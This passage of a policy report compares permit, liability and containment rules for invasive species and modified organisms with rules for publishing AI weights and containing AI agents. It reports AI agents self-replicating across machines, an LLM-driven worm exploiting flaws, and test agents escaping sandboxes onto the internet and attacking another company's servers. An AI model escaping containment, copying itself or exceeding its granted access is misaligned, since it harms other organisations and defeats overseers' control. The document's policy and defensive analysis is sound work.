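The comparison also gives some reason for optimism, because worms and viruses have been at large since the 1980s without overrunning the internet. An industry works to find and remove them, and sceptics expect stray AI agents to face the same constant opposition. But worms can do serious harm even if they can be contained. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage in 2017. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives the example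 of Emotet, malware that was spreading again within a year of a police operation by eight countries in 2021.

Past worms are a less reliable guide to how instruction worms will spread. A conventional worm has a fixed set of tricks, so patching the relevant flaws interrupts its spread. An instruction worm relies on the agent's readiness to follow instructions, which also makes the agent useful. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* concludes that no patch can remove this weakness. That is true of the model, but the sandboxing test shows that changing the software around it can still stop a particular worm.

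The other difference is that a worm driven by a language model can try another approach when one fails. Guan and colleagues built such a worm and ran it 15 times, for a week each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws. It copied itself to 20.4 machines on average, in chains of up to seven generations. It also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. The researchers had planted the flaws, so the average is weak evidence of how many machines the worm would reach in a well-maintained office. However, they also deliberately left out features that would have made it harder to detect.

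Guan and colleagues' worm also avoids the main weakness of personality self-replicators. It runs an open-weight model on the powerful machines it captures, and its copies on weaker machines send their queries to that model, so defenders have to find and clean the infected machines themselves.

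## Licensing and liability for deliberate release

Guan and colleagues built a worm that ran on a model whose developer had published the weights. A known organisation publishes weights on a known date, so publication is an obvious point for a government to control. Many governments already require a permit to introduce a new species or a genetically modified organism, and they could require one to publish weights. Alternatively, they could let developers publish without a permit but make them pay for any damage.

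### How a release permit works

New Zealand has one of the strictest permit systems for releasing new organisms, under its *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996*. Anyone who wants to release one must apply to the Environmental Protection Authority. According to Environment Guide's *Full Release*, the applicant must identify the organism, describe all its possible adverse effects on the environment, state what it is for, and report what foreign governments have decided about it.

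The authority must refuse an organism that is likely to significantly displace native species, damage natural habitats, harm people's health or reduce the country's genetic diversity. It must also refuse one that is likely to cause disease, unless that is the purpose, as with a fungus imported to kill a weed. If the organism passes, the authority considers whether it could form an undesirable self-sustaining population and how easy that population would be to eradicate. It can approve the release only if the benefits outweigh the harms, and it can refuse solely because it has too little information about the harms.

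| Approval | What it allows | Controls | Closest arrangement for an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Keeping the organism in a secure place, or testing a modified organism outdoors if the tester can retrieve or destroy all of it | Yes | Tests inside the developer's own systems |
| Conditional release | Use outside containment, usually for five years | Yes, and they can bind users | A hosted model that customers use under the developer's terms |
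| Full release | Free movement within New Zealand | None | Published weights |

The law originally had no category between containment and full release. Scoop's *Conditional release* reports that a royal commission on genetic modification pointed out this gap and compared the missing category to clinical trials. Parliament added the category through the *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Amendment Act 2003*.

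According to Environment Guide's *Conditional Release*, the authority can then limit how many people use the organism and whom they deal with. It can require training, monitoring and plans for accidents. When the approval expires, the organism must be destroyed or exported unless someone has obtained another approval. The authority can also reassess an approval and withdraw it without compensation, according to Environment Guide.

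The European Union's Directive 2001/18/EC sets up a similar system for genetically modified organisms. A company needs one consent for a field trial and another to sell the organism. It has to submit an environmental risk assessment and a monitoring plan. Consent to sell lasts at most ten years before renewal. The directive doesn't require proof that the benefits outweigh the harms, so a crop could be approved or refused regardless of how useful it is.

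In both systems, "release" covers more than it does in the pathway categories. The New Zealand Act defines it as allowing an organism to move around the country with no restrictions except those in two other laws. A nursery would therefore need release approval to sell a new species of garden plant, although the Convention on Biological Diversity counts plants that spread from gardens as escapes. The EU directive defines placing on the market as making an organism available to others, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". Lawmakers already require permits both for stocking a lake and for selling lupins, so deciding which of these publishing weights more closely resembles doesn't settle whether a developer should need a permit.

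Another part of the New Zealand Act seems to favour publishers. It defines heritable material as living material, such as spores, that can regenerate an organism "without human intervention". People have had to build and start agents from weights, which suggests that the downloader should apply for the permit. But in the tests by Air and colleagues, some agents downloaded published weights and started a working model themselves. A weights file becomes more like a spore as agents become able to do this more often.

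### What permits have prevented and what they cost

Some of the best evidence for permits comes from Australia, which has screened new plants since 1997 with 49 questions, such as what climate they need and whether they are weeds elsewhere. Doria Gordon and colleagues reported in 2008 that this method, tested in several parts of the world, rejected about 90% of major invaders and about 10% of harmless plants.

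Even with such good results, most rejections can be mistakes. Suppose importers propose 1,000 plants, of which 20 would become invaders. If the screening rejects 18 of the invaders and 98 of the 980 harmless plants, only about one rejection in six is correct. Reuben Keller, David Lodge and David Finnoff nevertheless calculated in 2007 that Australia's screening pays for itself. Invaders are rarely eradicated, so each one that gets in does damage for a long time.

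The permits for genetically modified crops have a worse reputation. Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues estimated in 2007 that getting one new modified maize approved in its main markets cost roughly $6 million to $15 million. In 2001 a seed company applied to sell an insect-resistant maize to European farmers. Twelve years later the EU's General Court ruled that the European Commission had failed to act on the application. The only modified crop that European farmers have grown commercially for long is a maize that regulators approved in 1998, before the present directive existed.

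New Zealand has no commercial modified crops either. By 2024 its government was planning to move the regulation of modified organisms from the Act to a separate law, according to the ministerial briefing *Joint ministers meeting on gene technology regulator*. It is hard to say what harm the permits have prevented, because farmers elsewhere grow these crops on a huge scale and the crops have not become major invaders.

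For AI models, the delay would matter more than the fee. A few million dollars is a small part of the cost of training a leading model, but an open model may lead its rivals for only a few months, so a permit that took two years would amount to a ban. If the permit took only two weeks, the regulator would have to rely heavily on the developer's own tests.

### Applying permits to published weights

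The developer is the obvious applicant for a new model, but it is less clear who should apply for a derivative. In the summer of 2026, people were adding derivatives of Qwen models so quickly that an authority examining each one would have had to decide a case about every seven minutes, day and night.

The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models avoid this by treating someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The guidelines aren't binding, but Technology's Legal Edge regards them as a good indication of how regulators will apply the law. In a draft statute, the policy writer Dean Ball instead treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the result.

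Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled a Qwen model's score on a mathematics competition by retraining it with a roughly estimated few millionths of the computing power used for its original training. This retraining would fall far below the EU's threshold. Ball's definition would include it, along with every hobbyist's work, unless the law exempted small projects in some other way.

Neither definition covers a person who launches an agent with no operator and doesn't change any weights. This is the AI case closest to a biological release, and in principle a permit suits it well, since one person makes one decision about one agent. But such a release could hardly pass New Zealand's test, because a self-sustaining population may be what the applicant wants. Boudry's proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents would have the same effect with less administration. The people most likely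 to launch such an agent are also the least likely to comply with either rule.

An authority that assessed a developer's model could use much of New Zealand's list. Testing whether agents can replicate, both alone and in groups, would help it judge whether a population could sustain itself. That population would be harder to eradicate if the model ran on cheap hardware than if it needed a large cluster, whose owner would probably notice it. The hardest part is predicting what a published model could do with tools that don't exist yet. If the authority could refuse whenever it lacked information, as New Zealand's can, it could use this uncertainty to refuse every capable model, so lawmakers would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

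New Zealand's rules for field tests suggest a way to reduce the uncertainty. The tester must recreate the conditions the organism would meet outside and be able to retrieve or destroy it afterwards. A developer that first offers a model only through its own servers meets both requirements fairly well, because it can watch what people build and still withdraw the model. However, it won't learn what they would do if they could retrain the weights without supervision.

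Conditions are the part of a permit that works least well for published weights. A licence can forbid downloaders to run agents without an operator, and large companies will probably obey it. But as Casper and colleagues point out, nobody can centrally monitor how people use an open model, and models are often modified many times in different countries, which makes it hard to establish who is accountable for harm. Meta's LLaMA had a licence, and its weights still leaked. If an authority later withdrew its approval, it could order a known user such as Airbnb to delete its copy, but it couldn't contact users it didn't know about.

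Some permit conditions could apply to other companies, such as a requirement that hosting companies verify customers who run the model as an agent. This would not cover people who run the model on their own hardware, but it would affect the many users who rent open models from hosts.

A refusal applies in only one country. If New Zealand refuses a plant, the sea and the customs service keep most of it out. If the United States refused to let a company publish a model and a Chinese developer published an equally good one four months later, the refusal would only have delayed the public availability of such a model by four months. Defenders could use that time to repair the software flaws the model was good at finding. But Chinese developers publish most of the leading open models, so an American refusal would often cause a shorter delay or none.

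Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts this point. In a July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, he supports mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but adds that testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree. He thinks limited cooperation is possible, at least on biological weapons, because China also has an interest in preventing them. He doesn't support banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

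### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on published models. The text as amended in July, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or for the companies that build on the model, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

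This exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, though the last duty has little point once anyone can download it. Developers don't have to wait for approval before releasing a model. The Commission can order them to withdraw one from the market, but if the weights have been published, this would mostly affect official download pages. The July amendments also postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems to December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, but those rules concern uses such as recruitment, not the publication of general models.

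The threshold is a poor guide to which models can copy themselves. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations in training as six times the number of parameters times the number of word fragments in the training data. Qwen3.6-27B, which spread through four countries in the demonstration by Air and colleagues, has 27 billion parameters. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion word fragments, the figure it gave for its earlier Qwen3 models, training took about 6 × (27 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 calculations. That is a little over half the threshold, so a model that can spread between prepared machines without human help may still qualify for the exemption. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but only after someone has noticed them.

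In the United States, the main binding rules on frontier models are state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Its main duties cover companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 calculations, whether or not they publish the weights. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect in January 2027.

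Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. The sponsors of all three laws expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, so in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) they called on the laboratories to agree among themselves on a verifiable limit to their pace.

Congress hasn't passed a comparable law. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the oversight of frontier developers that representatives of both parties introduced in July. The bill came out of a longer draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which LawAI traces to months of negotiation over whether federal law should override state AI laws. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills.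 Democrats won both houses in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by the same writers, suggests that states may still move faster than Congress.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, is the most prominent proposal for something closer to a permit. It sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, limits on AI that improves itself without human involvement, and control of the whole industry's pace.

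The testing principle bears most directly on publication. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that government agencies or organisations they license would test frontier models for several dangers, including loss of control. The proposal doesn't separate release from escape, because the government could use the same finding to block a model's commercial release, its training or its use inside the company.

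David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies get rules that suit them and burden their competitors. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the plan "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models". They reply that safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and customise.

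Sacks is right that fixed costs favour large companies, but his example depends on the law covering small custom models. In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. That test would exempt a business that adapted an open model for its own customers. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if Congress used a lower threshold.

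The exemption creates a different problem, because the danger from published weights doesn't depend on the publisher's income. A small company could publish a capable model that it had trained cheaply on a larger model's outputs. The June framework acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less computing power, and suggests that a test based on abilities may eventually make sense. Such a test would cover small publishers too, but it would impose on them the costs that worry Sacks, so lawmakers can't fully satisfy both concerns.

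Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells access to closed models. When it declined in July to sign the industry letter defending open weights, critics including Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reports that the letter had 77 signatories. Many of them also had an interest. Nvidia, for example, sells the processors that open models run on. Amodei himself wrote that a ban on Chinese open models would shield American companies from competition, which is a reason to examine his proposals closely but not evidence against them.

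The framework's remedies also work better for closed models. In extreme cases, an agency could require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use. OpenAI could comply within hours for a model on its own servers, but no developer could restrict access to weights that people had already downloaded. For open models, the agency would have to rely almost entirely on the assessment before publication.

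### Why polluters seldom pay for alien species

Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever causes environmental damage should pay for it. The EU's 2014 regulation on invasive alien species requires member states to aim to recover the costs of dealing with invaders on this basis, but they seldom succeed. The European Commission's *White Paper on Environmental Liability* (2000) gives three conditions for liability to work: the polluter is identifiable, the damage is concrete and quantifiable, and someone can show that the polluter caused it.

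With alien species, it is often impossible to identify who is responsible, prove that they caused the damage, or measure it. Nobody knows which ship brought the first zebra mussels to the Great Lakes. A garden plant may spread decades after hundreds of nurseries sold it, and by the time the damage is obvious, the importer may no longer exist. It is also hard to put a price on the decline of a native flower.

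The exceptions are mostly cases that somebody noticed quickly. In 2015 two people released hundreds of American lobsters and some crabs off Brighton, England, in a religious ceremony. The animals' origin was easy to trace, and the authorities paid fishermen to catch them, so part of the damage could be measured in money. In 2017 a court ordered the two to pay about £15,000 in fines, costs and compensation.

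Damage by AI agents often meets the conditions more easily. Hugging Face knew which servers it had to rebuild, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents within days. A company can usually put a price on lost data or staff time more easily than a government can on a damaged lake. The conditions are harder to meet for an agent running on downloaded weights, because its operator may be anonymous. Investigators who find a copy of the agent can often tell which published model it runs on, so the publisher may be the only party they can name, even if it had little to do with the harm.

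The same thing happened with an American lawn grass. In the early 2000s, the company Scotts tested a creeping bentgrass that it had modified to survive a weedkiller, and the grass escaped from field trials in Oregon. The added gene made the plants easy to trace to Scotts, which agreed to a $500,000 penalty in a 2007 settlement with the US government. The penalty was for breaking the rules of the trials, but Scotts would have been just as easy to identify if it had followed them.

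### Strict liability for things that escape

In most legal systems, a victim can sue someone whose carelessness caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. Some of the best-known strict liability rules developed around escapes of dangerous things rather than deliberate releases.

In *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868, a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. The water broke through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had to pay even though he had not been careless. A lower-court judge had reasoned that anyone who collects something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords limited the rule to unusual uses of land.

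English courts have interpreted the word "escape" strictly. In 1946 the House of Lords rejected a claim by a woman injured by an explosion inside a munitions factory, because nothing had left the factory. In a 1985 case about a tear gas canister that police fired into a shop, the judge doubted that the rule extended beyond accidents to deliberate releases, since other parts of the law deal with people who intentionally send something onto another's property.

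A 2012 case, in which a fire spread from a store of tyres to the building next door, is closer to the Hugging Face incident. The Court of Appeal held that the tyre dealer was not strictly liable under *Rylands*, partly because the tyres, the dangerous thing he had brought onto his land, had not left it. OpenAI's weights most likely stayed on its own machines too, while the agents' actions reached other companies' servers. The rule in *Rylands* protects only interests in land, so it would be of little help to a company that lost data. American law is more flexible, because many states impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities whether or not anything escapes. A court would still have to decide that testing an AI agent is such an activity.

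The rules on dangerous animals treat release and escape more evenly. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species is liable for the harm it does, even if it was well caged. Someone who loses or frees the animal remains its keeper until somebody else takes it over. A similar rule for AI would suit the case of an engineer who gives an agent a wallet and then abandons it. It would fit publication less well, because each person who downloads a copy would become its keeper, and the publisher would no longer be liable for the harm that copy does.

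The EU's Environmental Liability Directive of 2004 also covers both routes, making operators strictly liable for certain environmental damage from deliberate releases of modified organisms and from the contained use of modified microbes. Member states may excuse an operator who followed a permit and was not at fault. By contrast, Anthropic's June framework recommends that an AI developer's compliance with a federal safety law should not by itself protect it from liability under state law.

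| Rule | Accidental escape | Deliberate release | Main obstacle for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rylands v Fletcher* | Strict liability | Doubtful | Covers only damage to interests in land |
| Animals Act 1971 | Strict liability for dangerous species | The same | Covers only animals |
| Environmental Liability Directive | Strict liability for modified microbes | Strict liability for modified organisms | Covers only environmental damage |
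| New EU Product Liability Directive | Strict liability if a defect causes the harm | The same | Exempts non-commercial free software |

### Free software under the new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim for injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, though courts can presume either when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Companies can't claim, so the directive would not have helped Hugging Face.

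The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in that software as well as in the rest of the product. For example, a business that turns a volunteer's small model into a commercial assistant is liable for defects in the whole assistant, while the volunteer who published the model faces little risk of liability.

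The exemption applies less clearly to a large company that gives a model away to attract customers to its hosted service. A court might well hold the company liable because its purpose is commercial, even though the download is free. Courts will also have to decide whether weights count as open-source software if the training data and code stay secret.

Even a commercial publisher could argue that its model had no defect. If a downloader removed the safeguards and released the agent, the harm would come from a change the publisher didn't make, and the directive treats someone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. A victim would do better to argue that easily removable safeguards are a defect. But enough fine-tuning can remove any model's safeguards, so a court that accepted this argument would in effect be treating every open model as defective.

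The directive also doesn't cover many users, since a person who runs a stray agent at home isn't selling anything. The Commission had proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue AI operators for carelessness, but withdrew it in 2025. Victims can still sue under national negligence law if they can find the operator.

### Whether publishers should pay

A publisher is the last party that can stop a model from spreading, and it knows more about the model than downloaders do. If it had to pay for the damage, it would have a reason to test more carefully, delay release, or offer hosted access first. It can often pay more than an anonymous downloader. If enough people download the model, the publisher can also foresee that some will lose control of an agent, even if it can't tell which.

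Liability could be affordable for ordinary accidents. In the earlier example, 100,000 users each have a one-in-100,000 chance per year of losing control of an agent, so on average one agent is lost each year. If each lost agent does $200,000 of damage, liability would cost $2 per user per year. A company that charges for its model could add this to the price, but a publisher that gives its model away has nobody to charge, so it might stop publishing even if the model's benefits were far greater than the $2.

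The main objection to holding a model's publisher liable is that someone else made the decision that led to the harm. Courts don't normally make a nursery pay when a customer dumps a pond plant in a river, and they are even more reluctant if the customer meant to do damage. A publisher can also argue that the downloader would otherwise have used a rival's model, so publishing made little difference. That argument is fair if several equally capable models were already available, but the first developer to publish a more dangerous model can't use it.

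*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, explains that liability works better when the company understands the risk better than a regulator does, and regulation works better when the company couldn't pay for the harm or would probably avoid a lawsuit. For example, a developer worth $5 billion can pay at most 5% of the cost of a $100 billion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate losses, but insurers limit what they will pay.

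By Shavell's criteria, liability works better for escapes from a large laboratory than for open publication. The laboratory knows what tests it ran, keeps records, and can usually pay damages. After weights are published, harm is hard to trace through long chains of users, and the operators may be impossible to find, which favours a check before publication. This is nearly the reverse of the plan to use licensing and liability for deliberate release and containment alone for escape.

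In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests that better monitoring and clearer civil liability may deal with the immediate testing failures in the 2026 incidents. He thinks the larger question is who should be responsible when businesses release agents into general use, and he insists that people must answer for agents because people create them and give them tasks.

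Strict liability for publishers is easiest to justify when they leave downloaders little to decide, for example by publishing weights together with agent files that make the agent start and copy itself. For weights alone, ordinary negligence seems a better standard: a publisher would pay if it skipped tests that a careful developer would have done, or ignored the results. This rule would rarely affect a university that publishes a small speech model. The rule would still be hard to enforce against foreign publishers, because a victim can generally collect only from assets that a court can seize. Alibaba does business in Europe and so has something to lose there, unlike a start-up whose only presence is a download page.

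## Containment and vector rules for accidental spread

Making someone pay for an escaped mink does not recapture it, so governments also try to prevent accidents, using two kinds of rule. Containment rules apply to whoever keeps an organism and specify how securely they must keep it. Vector rules apply to whoever runs a ship or lorry, whatever is on board. A regulator can match a laboratory's security to the microbe in its freezer because the laboratory knows which microbe it has. A ship's captain doesn't know which organisms are in the ballast tanks, so the rule has to work without that information.

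### How the EU contains modified microbes

The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) covers work with genetically modified microbes under containment, mostly in laboratories and factories. Anyone who wants to use a building for such work must first notify a national authority. They must also assess the risk of each activity and put it in one of four classes.

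| Class | Risk | Before the work starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | The user records the assessment and keeps it for the authority |
| 2 | Low | The user notifies the authority, and waits up to 45 days if the building is new to work of this class |
| 3 | Moderate | The user waits for written consent, for up to 45 days in a building with earlier consent and up to 90 days elsewhere |
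| 4 | High | The same as class 3, with stricter containment |

If it is unclear which class applies, the stricter measures normally apply. If a failure could seriously endanger people outside, an emergency plan must exist before work begins, and the authorities must make sure that bodies an accident could affect are informed about the plan without having to ask. After an accident, the user must immediately tell the authority what happened, which microbes escaped and how many, and what the user has done in response. The European Commission keeps a register of accidents and their causes.

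Containment also determines where this law stops and the law on deliberate release begins. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the experience of Member States* (2026), a company that passes a modified plant or animal to somebody else without adequate containment is placing it on the market, which requires a different consent. It makes no difference whether the company wanted the organism to spread. By that reasoning, Meta released LLaMA when it sent the weights to researchers with only a licence to stop them from sharing the file, regardless of whose intentions the later leak went against.

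The European Commission's report covers 27 EU countries, Iceland and Norway from 2022 to 2024, and none of them reported an accident. This is partly because an accident has to involve a "significant" release, and the authorities mostly rely on biosafety officers to judge significance. Countries did report minor leaks, power cuts and equipment failures. Inspectors also found some users who had started work without notifying anyone, or in facilities not approved for it, and several authorities were short of staff. The record is still good, evidently because when a single barrier sometimes fails, the others usually hold.

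A containment barrier is harder to maintain when several parties share it. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a site at Pirbright in southern England, where a government institute and a vaccine company shared drains, and infected cattle on nearby farms. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from old pipes. People at the site had known that the pipes needed work but hadn't agreed who should pay. The package store in OpenAI's July incident was also a shared barrier. Many separate tests depended on it, so a flaw in it left a gap in the containment of all of them.

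### Containment inside AI companies

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the state laws in California and New York set containment classes for tests of AI agents. The AI Act does require developers of models with systemic risk to protect those models against theft. In 2023 Anthropic loosely modelled the levels in its safety policy on laboratory biosafety levels, but the policy is voluntary.

The EU classifies activities with microbes, so the same microbe can need more security in one experiment than in another. This approach would suit AI agents. OpenAI's hacking test, run with the safeguards off, was riskier than ordinary use, so the EU's approach would have required the company's strongest sandbox.

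OpenAI has since adopted much of what a containment rule might demand. It is moving model-written code into more isolated sandboxes, and it has redesigned its network controls so that one compromised program shouldn't be enough to reach the internet. It has also further restricted access to model weights. It now requires monitoring of agents' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. For its stronger Astra-class models, it requires this monitoring in every workload that involves tools.

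OpenAI has also changed how responders handle the most severe alerts. In June 2026, on-call staff saw agents misusing the package store and advised that the run could continue. Responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would have been quick enough in July, when the agents took most of a day to spread through Hugging Face's systems. It might be too slow for an agent that copies itself, since replication took 30 to 60 minutes in the tests by Air and colleagues. OpenAI says it eventually wants a system that shuts down severe cases without waiting for a person.

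In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators, calls relying on better sandboxes alone a "losing battle". Cotra says the agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for the remaining holes if their motives haven't changed. Fur farmers don't face this problem because mink don't become more capable each year, but they also can't train mink to stay put when the gate is open. OpenAI is trying to do roughly that with its models by rewarding them for recognising an impossible task and stopping, and by training them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. It is not yet clear whether this works on tasks unlike those in training, so for now it is a reason to add a second defence but a poor reason to relax sandboxing.

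Cotra wants common, uniformly enforced rules, because a company that pauses for safety loses time to one that doesn't. There is some agreement on what those rules might contain. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), written by a group from American, Chinese and other institutions, recommends that developers be able to detect and shut down agents that seriously misuse the company's computing power, and that they protect weights from theft by people and by AI systems. It warns that most such measures take more than two years to prepare. OpenAI rebuilt a good deal in the weeks after July, but it had to stop training to do so.

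An emergency plan would take fewer resources. OpenAI needed ten days to find every running version of the research model on its own computers. Under a plan modeled on the EU's, before a test starts, a developer would need a list of the running copies, the passwords it would have to cancel and the outside companies it would have to warn.

### Reporting and audits

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. An accompanying voluntary code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying out its own weights. California's law allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and New York's will allow 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027. Under California's narrow definition, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, though a separate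 category covers models that deceive their developer in ways that increase catastrophic risk. Since nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, OpenAI could have argued that it didn't need to report anything.

All these deadlines start when the developer finds out. OpenAI went public two days after its security alert of 19 July, well within any of them, but its agents had been on the internet since 8 July. A duty to report near misses would have applied earlier, because staff saw forbidden internet access in late May, but it would also produce many reports of trivial incidents. The EU's rules for microbes have the same weakness as California's: minor leaks never count as accidents, even though a series of them can reveal that containment is failing.

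METR has proposed that companies log all such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that an earlier METR study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. This could take weeks or months, and the investigators of the July attack had far less time and access.

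Victims currently have to ask for information too. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack so others could study them, and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defences.

Audits may become more regular. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start a month before they have a common standard to audit against. No Chinese developer has signed,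 nor have Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud companies.

### Ballast water rules

Campbell, Le and colleagues (2026) note in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to enhance marine biosecurity* that marine invasions often go undetected until the population is well advanced and nearly impossible to contain. Governments have therefore concentrated on the ships that carry the invaders, but they have moved slowly. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, had the problem on its agenda in the 1970s but did not adopt voluntary guidelines until 1991, according to the trade publication Marine Link.

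A binding convention followed in 2004. IMO's *Implementing the Ballast Water Management Convention* explains that it could take effect only a year after at least 30 states with 35% of the world's merchant tonnage had ratified it, which delayed it until September 2017. Older ships then had until September 2024, 33 years after the 1991 guidelines, to meet the final standard.

At first, most ships only had to exchange at least 95% of their ballast water far out at sea, where fewer coastal organisms would survive. Under the final standard, discharged water must contain fewer than ten living organisms of at least 50 micrometres (a twentieth of a millimetre) per cubic metre, and fewer than ten between 10 and 50 micrometres per millilitre. The standard also sets separate limits for cholera and two kinds of gut bacteria. Most ships need treatment equipment to comply.

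Each ship must carry a plan and a record book for its ballast water, and larger ships also need a certificate. Port inspectors can check these and take samples but mustn't delay the ship unduly while waiting for results. States that have joined the convention apply the same requirements to ships from states that haven't, so a shipowner gains little by registering in one of them.

The limits make introductions less likely but don't rule them out. A ship that discharges 10,000 cubic metres can comply and still release nearly 100,000 of the larger organisms. Cassey and colleagues concluded that establishment becomes unlikely only when introductions fall to single figures. But the organisms in a tank belong to many species and scatter in the harbour, so few species arrive as a large group.

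### Compliance and results

*Biological testing of ships' ballast water indicates challenges for the implementation* (Outinen, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) compiled samples of treated ballast water from 228 ships between 2017 and 2023. Nearly all met the limits for bacteria and smaller organisms, but 49% exceeded the limit for larger organisms.

| Samples | Over the limit for larger organisms | Median count in failed samples, per cubic metre |
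|---|---|---|
| Tests of newly installed equipment | 5 of 50 (10%) | 52 |
| Ships in service that volunteered | 37 of 84 (44%) | about 150 |
| Ships in service under compulsory testing in Orkney | 67 of 88 (76%) | about 4,200 |

The compulsory tests may have found more failures because owners of ships with faulty equipment don't volunteer. But the Orkney samples also came straight from the tanks, and the laboratory counted them by a method that may give higher numbers, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable. The compliance rate didn't change noticeably over the period. A dirty tank or a leaking valve caused four of the five failures of new equipment, and the treatment itself may have worked in those cases.

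*Ballast water management systems kill 93-95% of organisms, major international study demonstrates* (Wilson, 2024), a trade body's report, is more positive and finds that the equipment generally performs well. Equipment that kills 95% of organisms can still leave a ship over the limit. If a cubic metre of harbour water contains 3,000 of the larger organisms, the 150 survivors are fifteen times the limit. Inspectors also have trouble proving small violations, because counts vary from sample to sample. The EU's maritime safety agency, EMSA, describes a threshold for "gross non-compliance", set high enough that an inspector who finds it exceeded can be 99.9% sure that the ship broke the rule.

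The best evidence that a vector rule can work comes from a simpler rule for ships entering the North American Great Lakes. In 1993 Canada and the United States required incoming ships to replace fresh ballast water with seawater, which kills most freshwater organisms. Ships that declared no ballast were exempt. According to The Conversation's *Ballast water management is reducing the flow of invasive species*, most ships were exempt, and their "empty" tanks held an average of 47 tonnes of leftover water and 15 tonnes of sediment, both containing living animals. In 2006 and 2008 the two countries made all ocean-going ships flush their tanks with seawater, and inspectors boarded every ship.

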